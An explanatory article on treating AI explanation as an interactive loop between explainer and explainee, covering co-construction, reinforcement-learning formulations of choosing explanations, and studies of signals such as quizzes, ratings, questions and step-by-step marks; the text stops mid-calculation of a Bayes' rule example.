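# Explanation as a feedback loop, and how reinforcement learning is used to learn what to explain

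## What it means to treat explanation as a loop

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Many of its methods produce a finished explanation, such as an image with the influential pixels highlighted or a list of the features that counted most. Other work treats explaining as a loop between an explainer, the person or system that gives the explanation, and an explainee, the person (or a model standing in for a person) who receives it. The explainer uses the explainee's questions, guesses and mistakes to decide what to explain next. Some researchers use reinforcement learning to train explainers to make that decision well. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher reward.

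Suppose a program sorts photographs of small animals into spiders, beetles, bees and flies. A person asks why it labelled one photograph a spider and not a beetle, and the explainer answers that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. To check the person's understanding, the explainer shows a new photograph, of an animal with six legs, two wings and five eyes, and asks how the program will label it. The person says "beetle, because it has six legs," but the program labels it a fly. The explainer can tell from the wrong guess that the person understood the point about legs but concluded that any animal with six legs is a beetle. Repeating the point would not help the person tell beetles from flies, so the explainer now points out that, for this program, a beetle has two eyes and a fly has five.

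### The answer and the exchange

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller's survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, uses a program of this kind as its running example. Miller separates explanation as a product, which is an answer to a why-question, from two processes. In the first, someone works out the causes of the thing being explained and picks the few worth mentioning. In the second, the explainer and explainee exchange information until the explainee knows enough to understand those causes. "Because it has eight legs" is a product that a designer could print under the photograph, while the guess about the beetle and the reply to it exist only in the exchange.

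People usually ask why something happened instead of an alternative they expected, and they often leave the alternative unsaid, so a correct answer can still fail to help them. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door and is told that she was hot. As Miller points out, this answers the question if they expected her to leave the door shut, but not if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action. In conversation, the explainer can find out which alternative the person had in mind, but anyone who writes the answer in advance has to guess.

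The psychologist Denis Hilton argued in 1990 that explaining, unlike attributing a cause, requires an exchange between parties. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) takes up Hilton's argument and lets the explainee decide whether an explanation is sufficient. That seems to describe when people stop asking, but it is a weak test of understanding. The person in the example might well have been satisfied with the answer about legs, and only the guess about the next photograph exposed the mistake. A clickable display does not make a loop by itself either. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (2025) reports the argument that explanation is more than a single output or an interactive interface laid over one.

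### Building understanding together

Katharina Rohlfing of Paderborn University and a large group of colleagues from linguistics, psychology and computer science have developed this view in detail. They object to three habits in earlier work on explainability. First, researchers tend to treat the person receiving an explanation as passive, and to consider the explanation complete once it accurately describes the system's insides, whoever is reading. Second, when researchers do fit explanations to people, they often classify them beforehand by expertise, role or personality, and don't update the profile as the person's understanding changes. Third, they assume that the gap in the person's knowledge can be identified before the conversation starts, and they pay little attention to the different kinds of understanding that people may need. In the photograph example, however, a gap emerged during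 the conversation. The person asked about spiders and beetles, and the explainer's first answer led to the confusion about flies.

In the group's account, the explainer and explainee construct the understanding together, mainly through monitoring and scaffolding. Monitoring means checking what the other party has understood, as the explainer did with the test photograph. Scaffolding means adjusting the help to what the learner can currently manage. Psychologists took the term from studies of adults who give a child more help with a task when the child struggles and withdraw it as the child copes alone. Moving from legs to eyes was scaffolding, and so is saying nothing once the person can pick out flies unaided. The explainee contributed by adding "because it has six legs", so the explainer didn't have to wonder whether the wings had caused the confusion.

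The group also formalizes the account in simple terms. At each moment t, the explainee has a mental model of the explanandum, C(t). The explainer cannot see C(t) and works from an estimate of it, M(C(t)). This estimate is part of a partner model, the explainer's running record of what this explainee knows and attends to. The explainer also has a goal, G(t), for what the explainee should come to understand. Monitoring updates the estimate, and scaffolding responds to the difference between G(t) and M(C(t)). Both the goal and the estimate can change during the conversation. The group leaves open the questions an engineer has to answer, which are how to infer the estimate from a person's signals, how to measure the difference, and which explanation would reduce it.

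Some evidence suggests that monitoring matters. In an experiment by Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych, pairs of people who could not monitor each other at all made eight times as many errors in a joint task as pairs who could, though the task was not one of explaining. *Adaptation* (Buhl, Wrede and colleagues, 2026) describes early software systems as mostly treating a user's characteristics as static, and more recent ones as showing only initial abilities to adapt as they go. The chapter is part of a book-length extension of the account, *Social Explainable AI* (edited by Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues, 2026), which reports that technology development still largely ignores the social side.

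A direct trial with a language model gave a mixed result. Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, had people talk for up to fifteen minutes with Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, about the board game Quarto, black holes or the human sleep cycle. For some participants, the researchers told the model simply to explain; for others, they gave it definitions of monitoring and scaffolding and told it to practise both. Among the 277 people whose data the researchers kept, those in the second group rated the model as more co-constructive, at 4.1 against 3.7 on a five-point scale, but they understood no more on average. They answered 74.6% of the comprehension questions correctly, against 75.1% in the first group, and 69.5% of the questions about applying the knowledge, against 67.0%. Neither difference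 was significant.

Those averages may hide a wider spread of results, because with the fuller instructions more people did unusually well and more did unusually badly. The model readily asked questions to check understanding but made poor use of the replies. After people signalled that they had not understood, its explanations became simpler for sleep and black holes but considerably harder to read for Quarto, although only 14 dialogues contained such a signal. Explanation works as a loop only if the explainer can act on signs of confusion, so the study is better evidence about prompting this particular model than about monitoring and scaffolding in general. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found a more encouraging pattern in conversation logs, where people showed richer constructive engagement in conversations that contained scaffolded support, across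 all six kinds of task. But keen users may draw more support out of a model, and constructive engagement doesn't necessarily mean that people understood.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can be used to learn by trial and error which explanation should follow which sign of confusion. *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies* (Yeung, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) describes explanation as a feedback loop in the standard terms of reinforcement learning, all of which fit the photograph example.

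The *state* is the information the explainer has at a given moment, for example that this person can tell spiders from beetles and has just mistaken a fly for a beetle. The *action* is the next explanation, which might be about legs again, eyes, or the bee's stinger. The *reward* is a number that follows the action, for instance how many more photographs in a ten-photograph quiz the person now labels the same way as the program. A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions. A designer could write a policy by hand, such as "When someone confuses two animals, name a feature that separates them", and reinforcement learning searches for one that earns more reward.

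Some explanations bring a reward only later, and the *discount factor* γ, usually set between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. The goal is a policy that maximizes the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where r₁ is the reward for the present step and r₂ is the reward for the next. Suppose the person cannot find five eyes in the photograph because three of them are tiny dots on top of the fly's head. Pointing out the dots gains no photographs on the quiz right away, but it lets the next explanation, about how many eyes each animal has, gain three. Mentioning the stinger would gain one photograph now and allow one more to be gained on the next turn. With γ at 0, only the present reward counts, so the explainer mentions the stinger. With γ at 0.9, the stinger is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 and the dots are worth 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the explainer points out the dots first.

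In a *bandit* problem, named after the slot machine, each choice earns its reward immediately and has no effect on later situations. A bandit explainer can use information about the person and learn which explanations tend to score well, but it would never choose the dots. In a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, each action earns a reward and also changes the state that follows. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. This is a strong assumption for explanation. One person may answer "beetle" because of the six legs and another may pick the word at random, but if the state records only the answer, the explainer will treat them alike.

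When the explainer is a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each text it could write. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the older training method, which collects people's preferences between answers, uses them to train a reward model that scores answers, then applies reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has the model write several answers to the same prompt and gives each a reward. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. GRPO doesn't need the second network that earlier methods used to estimate expected reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred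 and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

For the fly photograph, GRPO would need a score for each of several candidate explanations, while DPO would need only a judgement that talking about eyes was better than repeating the point about legs. Either way, someone has to decide what makes an explanation better. Lambert describes a recent move towards rewards that a program can verify. These work well for mathematics problems with known answers, but there is no known answer to check a person's understanding against. A common substitute is to ask the explainee to predict what the model will do.

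### Predicting a model and describing it truly

In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) discuss this criterion as simulatability, which is whether a person can easily predict the model's output for a given input. Applied to explanations, it measures how well the explainee predicts outputs after seeing an explanation. Weld and Bansal prefer to ask whether the person can predict how the output would change if one feature changed. Faithfulness is a separate property that measures how accurately the explanation describes what produced the output.

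One of their examples shows how the two can differ. Rich Caruana and colleagues built a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying of pneumonia by adding up 56 terms, each for a single feature or a pair of features. One term lowers the estimate for patients with asthma, which would surprise doctors. They concluded that the asthma patients in the data had typically received prompt and aggressive treatment, which the model had no feature for.

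Suppose an explainer gives a doctor the false explanation that the model lowers its risk estimate for asthma patients because it accounts for their prompt treatment. The explanation would score high on simulatability because the doctor would predict the model's outputs well for patients like those in the data. But for an asthma patient who has had no treatment, the doctor would expect a high estimate and the model would produce a low one. If the explainer instead gave the doctor all 56 terms with their exact values, the explanation would be completely faithful, but hardly any doctor could add them up at the bedside.

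Weld and Bansal see a general tension between concise explanations and accurate ones. They propose a loop in which people drill down into an explanation until they are satisfied with their understanding. This helps if the deeper layers are accurate, but it does not help with the story about treatment, because that story is satisfying even though it is wrong. Training that rewards only correct predictions would also leave the story in place as long as the quiz included no untreated patients.

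### Adapting to one explainee, learning from many

People use the word "adaptive" for two abilities. An explainer can adapt to one explainee during a conversation by updating its estimate of that person and changing the next explanation accordingly. In the terms above, the state changes while the policy stays the same. An explainer can also learn across explainees, which changes the policy. Developers gather results from many people, or from simulators (models that predict what a person would do or conclude), and use them to improve the policy used with later explainees.

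A program that prints "eight legs" under every spider does neither. Nor does a fixed course of demonstrations, even one carefully ordered from easy to hard. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes graded demonstrations of this sort, used to teach people how a robot behaves, and later work that adds remedial lessons for the misconceptions a learner has picked up. With these remedial lessons, the teaching begins to adapt to the learner.

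A system can adapt its explanations without learning a policy for explaining. *Providing personalized Explanations* (2023) describes a system built on formal logic in which the explainee responds to each part of an explanation and the explainer revises its belief about whether the explainee understood. In the dialogue system described in *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026), the best strategy varies with the system's changing beliefs about the explainee. The model that Fichtel and colleagues prompted also adapted, though unevenly. It was trained on a great deal of text, but not on whether earlier participants had understood its explanations.

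A system can also learn without adapting to each listener. Developers could use GRPO to train a language model on listeners' quiz scores until it wrote one very good paragraph about each photograph. The model might learn to mention eyes first, because many listeners mistake flies for beetles, but it would still give an entomologist the same paragraph. A system that both learns and adapts would train on many conversations and include the current listener's guesses in its state.

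The two abilities also fail for different reasons. An explainer that adapts badly has usually assessed the person incorrectly. A learned policy may assess the person correctly and still choose the wrong explanation, because the people or simulators it was trained with made different mistakes than this person does.

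## Writing the loop as a reinforcement learning problem

Researchers have treated teaching as a sequential decision problem since at least 1962, when Richard Smallwood wrote a doctoral dissertation on machines that adapt their teaching to the student. In 2020, Yeung and colleagues took the same approach to explaining a classifier's outputs. Their paper describes a general framework in which an explainer could learn from many people what to explain next. In their online experiment, explainers adapted to one person at a time by following rules the researchers had written in advance.

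### The parts of the problem

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto separate an agent, which makes the choices, from an environment, which is everything else. Yeung and colleagues assign the roles of agent, environment, state, action and reward as follows.

| Role | In the framework | In the experiment |
|---|---|---|
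| Agent | The policy that selects explanations | A fixed rule |
| Environment | The explainee | A person recruited online |
| State | What the explainer observes of the explainee's mental model | The person's latest quiz scores in four categories |
| Action | An explanation | A saliency map or a prototype |
| Reward | Simulatability | The score on the next quiz |

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, and this includes the explainee. An explainer can choose which picture to show, but not what the explainee concludes from it. The reward is also outside the agent. It comes from the explainee's answers, so the explainer cannot raise it just by becoming more confident that it has explained things well.

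Sutton and Barto also warn that the reward has to express the real goal. A chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may capture many and still lose the game. Yeung and colleagues likewise call simulatability a proxy for interpretability, because people can learn to predict a model without understanding much about it.

This division of roles gives the explainee less to do than Rohlfing and colleagues had in mind. The framework lets a designer include the explainee's questions and changes of goal in the state, but people in the experiment could influence the next explanation only through their answers to assigned tasks.

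### Choosing one explanation and choosing a sequence

In each round, the explainer should choose the explanation that will leave this person best able to predict the classifier. In outline, the selection rule is:

eₜ = argmaxₑ p(classifier | e, sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state in round t, e is any available explanation, and "argmax" means the e that gives the largest value. In this rule, p is a score rather than the usual probability. It measures how interpretable the classifier is to a person in state sₜ who has received explanation e.

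The notation comes from *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* by Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018). They looked for the model M with the highest value of p(X|M)p(M), where p(X|M) is high if M fits the data X, and p(M) is high if people find M interpretable. To measure p(M), they timed how long people took to work out which label M would give to an example, and subtracted the average time from a fixed maximum. With a maximum of 60 seconds and an average of 20, for instance, the score would be 40. Yeung and colleagues counted correct predictions instead of seconds.

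Since p depends on how people respond, nobody can calculate it from the explanation alone. Lage and colleagues needed a user study for every model they scored, so they used a statistical model to predict which candidates were worth a study. An explainer in the middle of a conversation has a harder task, because showing an explanation changes the person's mental model. If it shows one of eight available explanations, it can never find out how the other seven would have done. It therefore has to predict p, either by using a rule of thumb or by learning from the results of earlier explainees, which is the purpose of reinforcement learning here.

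The selection rule looks only one round ahead. Over a sequence of T rounds, the quantity to maximize is the cumulative reward:

G = Σ γᵗ⁻¹rₜ, summed over the rounds t = 1 to T

This is the usual discounted sum, with rₜ as the simulatability score after the explanation in round t. Yeung and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0 in their experiment, so in each round only the next score counted.

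### The experiment

The explanandum was a classifier that told apart two characters in cursive Japanese script, with an accuracy of 0.85. Call the characters A and B, and count A as the positive class. The classifier's outputs then fall into four categories:

- true positives, which are As that it labels A;
- false positives, which are Bs that it labels A;
- true negatives, which are Bs that it labels B;
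- false negatives, which are As that it labels B.

The researchers prepared two explanations for each category, eight in all. One was a saliency map, which highlights the influential pixels. They produced these maps with deep Taylor decomposition. The other was a prototype, a representative example of the category. For instance, a prototype of a false positive is a typical B that the classifier mistakes for an A.

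Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In a first, baseline round, they saw one example of each character and no explanation. In each of the five experimental rounds that followed, they received an explanation, answered questions about satisfaction, and predicted the classifier's output for twelve test images, three from each category.

The equal numbers in each category prevent people from doing well merely by learning to read the script. Someone who could read both characters perfectly and assumed the classifier could too would predict its output correctly for about 85% of ordinary images. In the twelve-image quiz, the same person would score 50%, because the classifier gets six of the images right and six wrong. Hase and Bansal (2020) had balanced their tests for the same reason in *Evaluating Explainable AI*.

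Yeung and colleagues ran three experiments, one with only the saliency maps, one with only the prototypes and one with all eight explanations. Each compared a policy that responded to the participant's answers with a policy that picked explanations at random. In total, 488 people completed all or part of the task.

### One round, worked through

The responsive policy followed a rule of thumb and explained the category that the participant predicted worst. Suppose that someone correctly predicts 3 of 3 true positives, 2 of 3 false positives, 1 of 3 true negatives and 2 of 3 false negatives. True negatives are the weakest category, so the policy picks an explanation of a true negative. In the prototype experiment, the explanation would be a typical B that the classifier correctly labels B.

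Suppose the scores on the next quiz are 3, 1, 3 and 2. The reward is 9 out of 12, and the state has also changed. The participant now expects the classifier to label nearly every B correctly, and so fails to predict its mistakes on Bs. False positives are now the weakest category, so the policy next chooses a B that the classifier mislabels as an A.

With all eight explanations available, the rule can use the scores to choose a category, but not to choose between a map and a prototype for explaining it. The rule also assumes that an explanation helps most in the weakest category. This is sensible but not always true, because the classifier's mistakes may follow no pattern that a person can see. If explanations of false positives rarely help, a policy trained on many participants could learn to choose others, whereas the fixed rule would keep choosing them.

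Three images per category is also a very short test. If a participant had a two-in-three chance of being right about any image, regardless of category, they would still get no more than one image right in at least one of the four categories in about 70% of quizzes. The policy would then treat bad luck as a gap in understanding. Such errors make the responsive policy behave more like the random one, so the experiment may understate what an explainer could achieve with a more accurate estimate of what the person understands.

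### What happened to the scores

In all three experiments, scores at first rose above the baseline under both policies. With saliency maps, the two policies then performed about equally well, and scores levelled off. With prototypes, scores also levelled off, but participants under the responsive policy had a higher average in every round. When all eight explanations were available, the responsive policy was also consistently ahead, and scores were still rising at the end.

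Where the responsive policy was ahead, Yeung and colleagues report medium to large improvements over the starting point for both policies, with a Cohen's d above 0.5. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores. Here it measures how much participants improved on their own starting round under each policy. The benefit of responding to a person's answers is the gap between the two policies, which is smaller and hard to estimate because the scores varied widely. The researchers suggest that people may have reacted differently to the same explanations, and note that they could not monitor fatigue or attention online. They conclude only that such policies "may" increase interpretability. Including people who completed just part of the task adds some doubt about the later rounds, because those who stayed may have differed from those who left.

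The flat result for saliency maps may be due more to the maps than to the policy. Deep Taylor decomposition works back from the classifier's output to the pixels, one layer at a time. Each step multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that under fairly general conditions a long product of such matrices converges to a rank-1 matrix. A rank-1 matrix turns every input into the same pattern, differing only in scale or sign, and normalizing the map for display removes the difference in scale.

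As a result, the layers nearest the output, which determine the label, have little influence on the map. Sixt and colleagues showed this with a closely related method that uses the same rule. For the same photograph, the maps explaining the labels "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" were almost identical. If the maps for the Japanese characters had the same problem, they would show which strokes stood out in an image but little about why the classifier labeled it A rather than B, and no policy could gain much by choosing among them. However, the effect grows with network depth, and Yeung and colleagues did not test their own maps for it.

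They offer two possible reasons for the steady rise with all eight explanations. Maps and prototypes may supply complementary information, or the wider choice may have let the policy match people's preferences. Hase and Bansal's results give some reason to doubt that combining types helps. They had students predict the outputs of classifiers for film reviews and for personal income data, before and after seeing explanations. Students rated a method that combined four kinds of explanation among the best, but it raised their accuracy by only 3.8 percentage points for the reviews and 0.3 for the income data, and neither gain was distinguishable from zero. However, those students received the four kinds together, and people may absorb more when they see one at a time. A larger stock of explanations could also postpone the levelling-off because participants run out of new material later.

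### What random selection leaves open

Participants in the experiment with Japanese characters may have improved partly through practice. Hase and Bansal dealt with this problem in their own study by testing people twice, first after showing them sixteen examples with the classifier's outputs but no explanations, and again after showing them the same examples with explanations. The change in score reflected what the explanations had added. In the experiment with Japanese characters, the baseline round showed one image of each character, and every later round added new material along with the explanation. A prototype is itself an example, and people may learn from it as they would from any other labelled image. But practice would have helped people under both policies, so it does not explain the difference between them.

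A better rival explanation for that difference is coverage. If a policy picks one of the four categories at random in each of five rounds, only 23% of participants will receive explanations of all four, and the average participant will see about three. The responsive policy tends to leave a category once the person has improved at it, so its participants probably saw a wider range. A fixed sequence that cycled through all four categories would provide the same coverage without using anyone's answers. If the responsive policy had beaten that sequence, the result would have been much better evidence that observing the mental model helps. The comparison with random selection supports the more modest conclusion that a simple rule for directing explanations at weak spots is probably better than no rule, at least with prototypes.

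### Looking more than one round ahead

The experiment also leaves out the part of the framework that deals with later rewards. For example, the participant who scored 3, 2, 1 and 2 might have two rounds left. True negatives are the weakest category, and the explainer can show either a prototype or a saliency map. The prototype would make a typical B easier to recognize and raise the score to 9. The map would highlight the tail of the character, but on its own it would leave the score at 8 because the participant has not yet seen a typical tail.

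In the last round, the explainer shows whichever one it held back. If the map came first, the person now knows to look at the tail of the prototype, and the score jumps to 11. If the prototype came first, it is no longer on the screen when the map draws attention to the tail, and the score stays at 9. The numbers are invented, but they give the explainer a real choice:

| Shown first | Score in the next round | Score in the last round | Total with γ = 0 | Total with γ = 0.9 |
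|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 + 0.9 × 9 = 17.1 |
| Saliency map | 8 | 11 | 8 | 8 + 0.9 × 11 = 17.9 |

The explainer begins with the prototype when the discount factor γ is 0, and with the map when γ is 0.9. The two orders have equal value when γ is 0.5. Sutton and Barto call an agent with a γ of 0 "myopic".

However, raising γ would not be enough if the state contained only the four quiz scores. The participant still scores 3, 2, 1 and 2 after seeing the map, so the explainer observes the same state as before. A policy that assigns one action to each state will keep showing the map and never show the prototype, and the participant will never reach 11.

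The four scores alone therefore break the Markov assumption, which *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains is best understood as a requirement on the state. In the example, adding the last explanation the person saw to the state would be enough to meet it. For real people, the state would need more information. Yeung and colleagues say that scores may have levelled off because of information overload, fatigue or shifts of attention, and suggest that an explainer could observe such factors as part of the mental model.

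Each addition makes the policy harder to train. Four whole-number scores from 0 to 3 can combine in 256 ways. Recording which of eight explanations came last raises this to 2,048 states, and trying all eight explanations in every state would mean testing 16,384 combinations. If all 488 participants had finished all five rounds, they would have supplied 2,440 observations. A learning method can generalize between similar states, so it doesn't need to see every combination, but this gap helps explain why the researchers expected training to require much more data on people's behaviour.

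There are good reasons to start with a myopic rule. The psychologist Richard Atkinson used one in 1972 to teach German vocabulary. His model allowed for students learning a word temporarily and then forgetting it, which made the best sequence of words hard to compute. He therefore chose each word as though it were the last, picking the one most likely to become permanently learned. Atkinson estimated his model's probabilities from student data, but the rule for the Japanese characters used no such estimates and was the same for every participant.

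Delayed rewards also make it harder to tell which action led to them. Shen (2018), in *Exploring Induced Pedagogical Strategies Through a Markov Decision Process Framework*, trained policies that decided whether a tutoring program should show students a solved problem or have them solve it themselves. Policies trained with immediate rewards were more effective than those trained with delayed ones, but only among students whose learning depended on the policy. An explainer that receives a score after every round can still plan ahead if its discount factor is above 0, as in the example with γ at 0.9. The quizzes in the experiment with Japanese characters would have suited training with immediate rewards well, because they provided a score after each explanation.

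Yeung and colleagues left that training to future work, for which they proposed bandit methods or deep reinforcement learning, so their experiment cannot show whether a learned policy would beat a hand-written one. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) later trained policies on records of people's decisions and tested them on new participants. The participants consistently made more accurate decisions with help from policies trained for accuracy, but policies trained to promote learning improved their learning only some of the time.

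## Finding out what the explainee does not understand

In the experiment with Japanese characters, the explainer learned about each person only from a twelve-image quiz after every explanation. In ordinary conversation, people also ask questions, nod, say that an answer was helpful, or say nothing. An explainer can use any of these signals to estimate the explainee's mental model. Some signals reveal far more than others, but the most revealing ones take the explainee the most effort to give.

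| Signal | What it can reveal | What it costs the explainee | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | A gap the person has noticed, and often the alternative they expected | Finding words for the gap | It may rest on a false assumption, and nobody asks about a gap they have not noticed |
| Answer to a test item | A gap the person may not have noticed | Time, effort and sometimes frustration | Lucky guesses hide gaps, and slips look like gaps |
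| Nod or "mm-hm" | That the person is listening | Almost nothing | It looks like understanding or agreement |
| Satisfaction rating | How the explanation felt | A few seconds | A wrong explanation can feel just as good |
| Silence | Little, though a long pause may hint at difficulty | Nothing | It fits understanding, confusion and boredom |

### Nods, glances and silence

According to *Towards Social & Engaging Peer Learning* (2020), listeners use nods and short sounds such as "hmm" to signal different things, including engagement, understanding and the clarification of ideas. The scoring guide of *UUBench* (2026), a test for conversational avatars, counts confusing these meanings as an error. An avatar scores −1 if it briefly mistakes a head movement that only acknowledges receipt for tentative agreement. It earns the top score of +3 if the person confirms only part of a matter and the avatar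 goes ahead with that part and leaves the rest open.

Eye movements have a similar problem. *Gaze as Evidence for Common Grounding* (2026) analysed 26 recorded explanations. The participants had watched their own recordings afterwards and judged how well the explainee had understood at various moments. Of the gaze measures, simple measures of where people looked best predicted the explainers' judgements, but most of the more elaborate measures did better at predicting the explainees' own. A system that learned to read faces from explainers' judgements might therefore learn to recognise what looks like understanding to an explainer, rather than whether the explainee understands.

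Silence is even harder to interpret, although its timing may help. *Long-Term, in-the-Wild Study of Feedback about Speech Intelligibility for K-12 Students* (2021), which studied pupils attending school through a telepresence robot, catalogued the cues that show whether listeners have understood a speaker and listed the timing of turns separately from sound and video. Those listeners may have paused because they had not caught the words, but a person reading an explanation on a screen may pause because it is long.

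Relying on people to speak up when they are lost is risky. In the study by Fichtel and colleagues, few people signalled confusion to the model told to monitor and scaffold, although many of their test answers were wrong. Many probably did not know what they had misunderstood, or did not think their confusion was worth typing out.

### What ratings measure

It is easy to ask people whether they understood, and their answers are usually encouraging. In the same study, Fichtel and colleagues had people rate their own comprehension before and after the conversation. The average rose from 2.4 to 3.7 out of 5 with the simple instructions and from 2.5 to 3.8 with the fuller ones. People probably learned something, but the researchers gave the factual test only afterwards, to avoid teaching people the answers, so nobody can tell how much of the rise reflected knowledge rather than confidence.

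*Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) analysed 397 conversations between people and language models about social and political issues. Richer explanations were associated with greater knowledge only to the extent that people mentally engaged with them. Their association with confidence was partly explained by people's reflections on what they had read. This statistical analysis cannot establish causes, but it suggests that an explainer could raise confidence without raising knowledge by the same amount.

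Explainees may also give higher ratings to explanations that agree with them. In pilot trials for *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, people often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. This is nearly the opposite of what a rating should measure when the explainer is trying to correct a misconception.

### Letting the explainee ask

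The explainer learns more from a question, because the person has to choose what to ask about. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system that uses video clips to answer questions about an agent's behaviour. In the paper's main example, the agent drives a green car on a four-lane road among blue cars.

The researchers first let people in pilot trials ask in their own words. About an agent playing the arcade game Frogger, people wrote requests such as "The Frog can jump longer", which were too vague for a program to search for. The researchers therefore replaced free text with drop-down menus. The final system works as follows:

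1. Before anyone asks a question, the system records the agent driving and labels each frame with simple facts, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car".
2. The user describes the start and end of the clip they want to see and can add a condition on what happens in between. For instance, the car might start in lane 1 behind another car, stop being behind a car at some point, and finish in lane 4.
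3. The system translates these choices into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The example becomes *lane 1 ∧ behind ∧ F(¬behind) ∧ FG(lane 4)*. Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", F means "at some point" and G means "from then on".
4. The system turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the recorded frames in order and stops when it has just read a matching stretch. That gives the clip's last frame. A reversed automaton then reads backwards to find the first.
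5. The user watches up to four matching clips, then asks for more or changes the query.

ASQ-IT never estimates what the user understands. If an expert and a beginner enter the same query, it draws their clips from the same set. Users have to notice the gaps in their own understanding and decide what to look at next.

Using these queries takes some training. Forty people without special expertise spent about ten minutes learning the system and then matched queries to clips or descriptions. About 90% answered correctly on four of the six questions. In nearly all the mistakes, people either mixed up "behind" and "in front of" or ignored the condition on the middle of the clip. If someone made one of these mistakes when writing a query, an explainer that took the query literally would answer the wrong question.

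In a second study, thirteen graduate students tried to find out what made a faulty agent suddenly start trying to hit other cars. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five used HIGHLIGHTS, which picks important moments for the user to watch. Four of the eight ASQ-IT users eventually named the exact trigger, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. Amitai and colleagues report that average scores rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3 with ASQ-IT and fell from 2.0 to 1.4 with HIGHLIGHTS. The fall is partly due to the scoring, because people could earn 2 points early on by listing the right trigger among several guesses, but had to choose one at the end. With so few participants, the study is more useful for showing how people ask questions than for comparing the systems.

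One student, for example, asked for clips that ended in lane 1, hoping to see the agent try to get there and fail. ASQ-IT only returns clips that match the query, so a failed attempt could not appear. The experimenter sitting in on the session noticed the misunderstanding and explained it. Another student grew more confident in an answer that was only partly right, which the researchers attribute to confirmation bias. People tend to ask about what they already suspect, so a system that only answers questions may not correct their other mistakes.

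### Marking each step

In the system described in *Providing personalized Explanations*, the explainee marks each part of the explanation with 1 if they can accept or follow it and 0 if they cannot, so they don't have to formulate a question. Suppose a sick person asks a chatbot why they should drink more water. The chatbot replies that being sick can lead to fluid loss and that drinking replaces the fluid. The explanation has three parts, "you are sick", "you lose fluid" and "you should drink more", and the person marks them 1, 0, 0.

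Before these marks arrive, the chatbot may be unsure of three things: whether the person accepts that they are sick, whether they can follow the step from sickness to fluid loss, and whether they can follow the step from fluid loss to drinking. Each answer could be yes or no, so there are eight possible descriptions of this person. The chatbot narrows them down as follows:

- The 1 for "you are sick" rules out the four descriptions in which the person doesn't accept this.
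- The 0 for "you lose fluid" must be due to the step from sickness to fluid loss, because the person accepts the starting point. Two descriptions remain.
- The 0 for "you should drink more" rules out nothing. Anyone who is lost at fluid loss will also be lost at a conclusion that depends on it, whether or not they could have followed the last step.

If the marks had been 0, 0, 0, four descriptions would have remained. Luo, Studer and Dastani's *Tailoring Explanations Through Conversation*, an extended version of the paper, explains why. When someone rejects both a conclusion and one of its premises, the explainer cannot tell whether the step between them is also a problem, so it infers nothing about the step.

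The chatbot then looks for another explanation. It discards any that contain a part the person is known not to accept or understand. From the rest, it picks the one with the fewest doubtful parts or, in a tie, the fewest steps. Here it says that being sick makes you thirsty, so you should drink more, which is simpler than explaining at length why sickness leads to fluid loss. The person marks every part 1 and the conversation ends.

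Luo and colleagues proved that such a conversation ends with the person able to justify the claim, as long as the explainer knows at least one explanation the person can understand. This is because there are finitely many explanations to try, and truthful marks never rule out one that would work.

The proof therefore depends on accurate marks, and the researchers did not test the method on people. Someone might mark 1 out of politeness, or because they wrongly think they have understood, like the person who mistook a fly for a beetle. A false 1 eliminates the correct description of the person, and no later mark can restore it.

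### Learning from a wrong answer

An explainer can recover from misleading signals if it assigns a probability to each description of the person instead of ruling descriptions out. Suppose a delivery robot treats driving through mud as equal in cost to three moves. It has just shown someone that it will go two moves out of its way to avoid a patch of mud. The explainer considers two hypotheses about what the person now believes:

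- *Moderate*: the robot dislikes mud but will cross it to avoid a long detour. This is correct.
- *Never*: the robot avoids mud whatever the detour.

Suppose the explainer starts with a probability of 0.7 for "moderate" and 0.3 for "never". It then gives the person a test in which avoiding the mud would take four extra moves. The robot would drive through the mud, because the penalty for mud is only as large as the penalty for three moves. The person wrongly predicts a detour.

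Someone who believes "never" would give this answer perhaps 90% of the time. Someone who believes "moderate" might give it 10% of the time, by miscounting the moves. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of "never" is:

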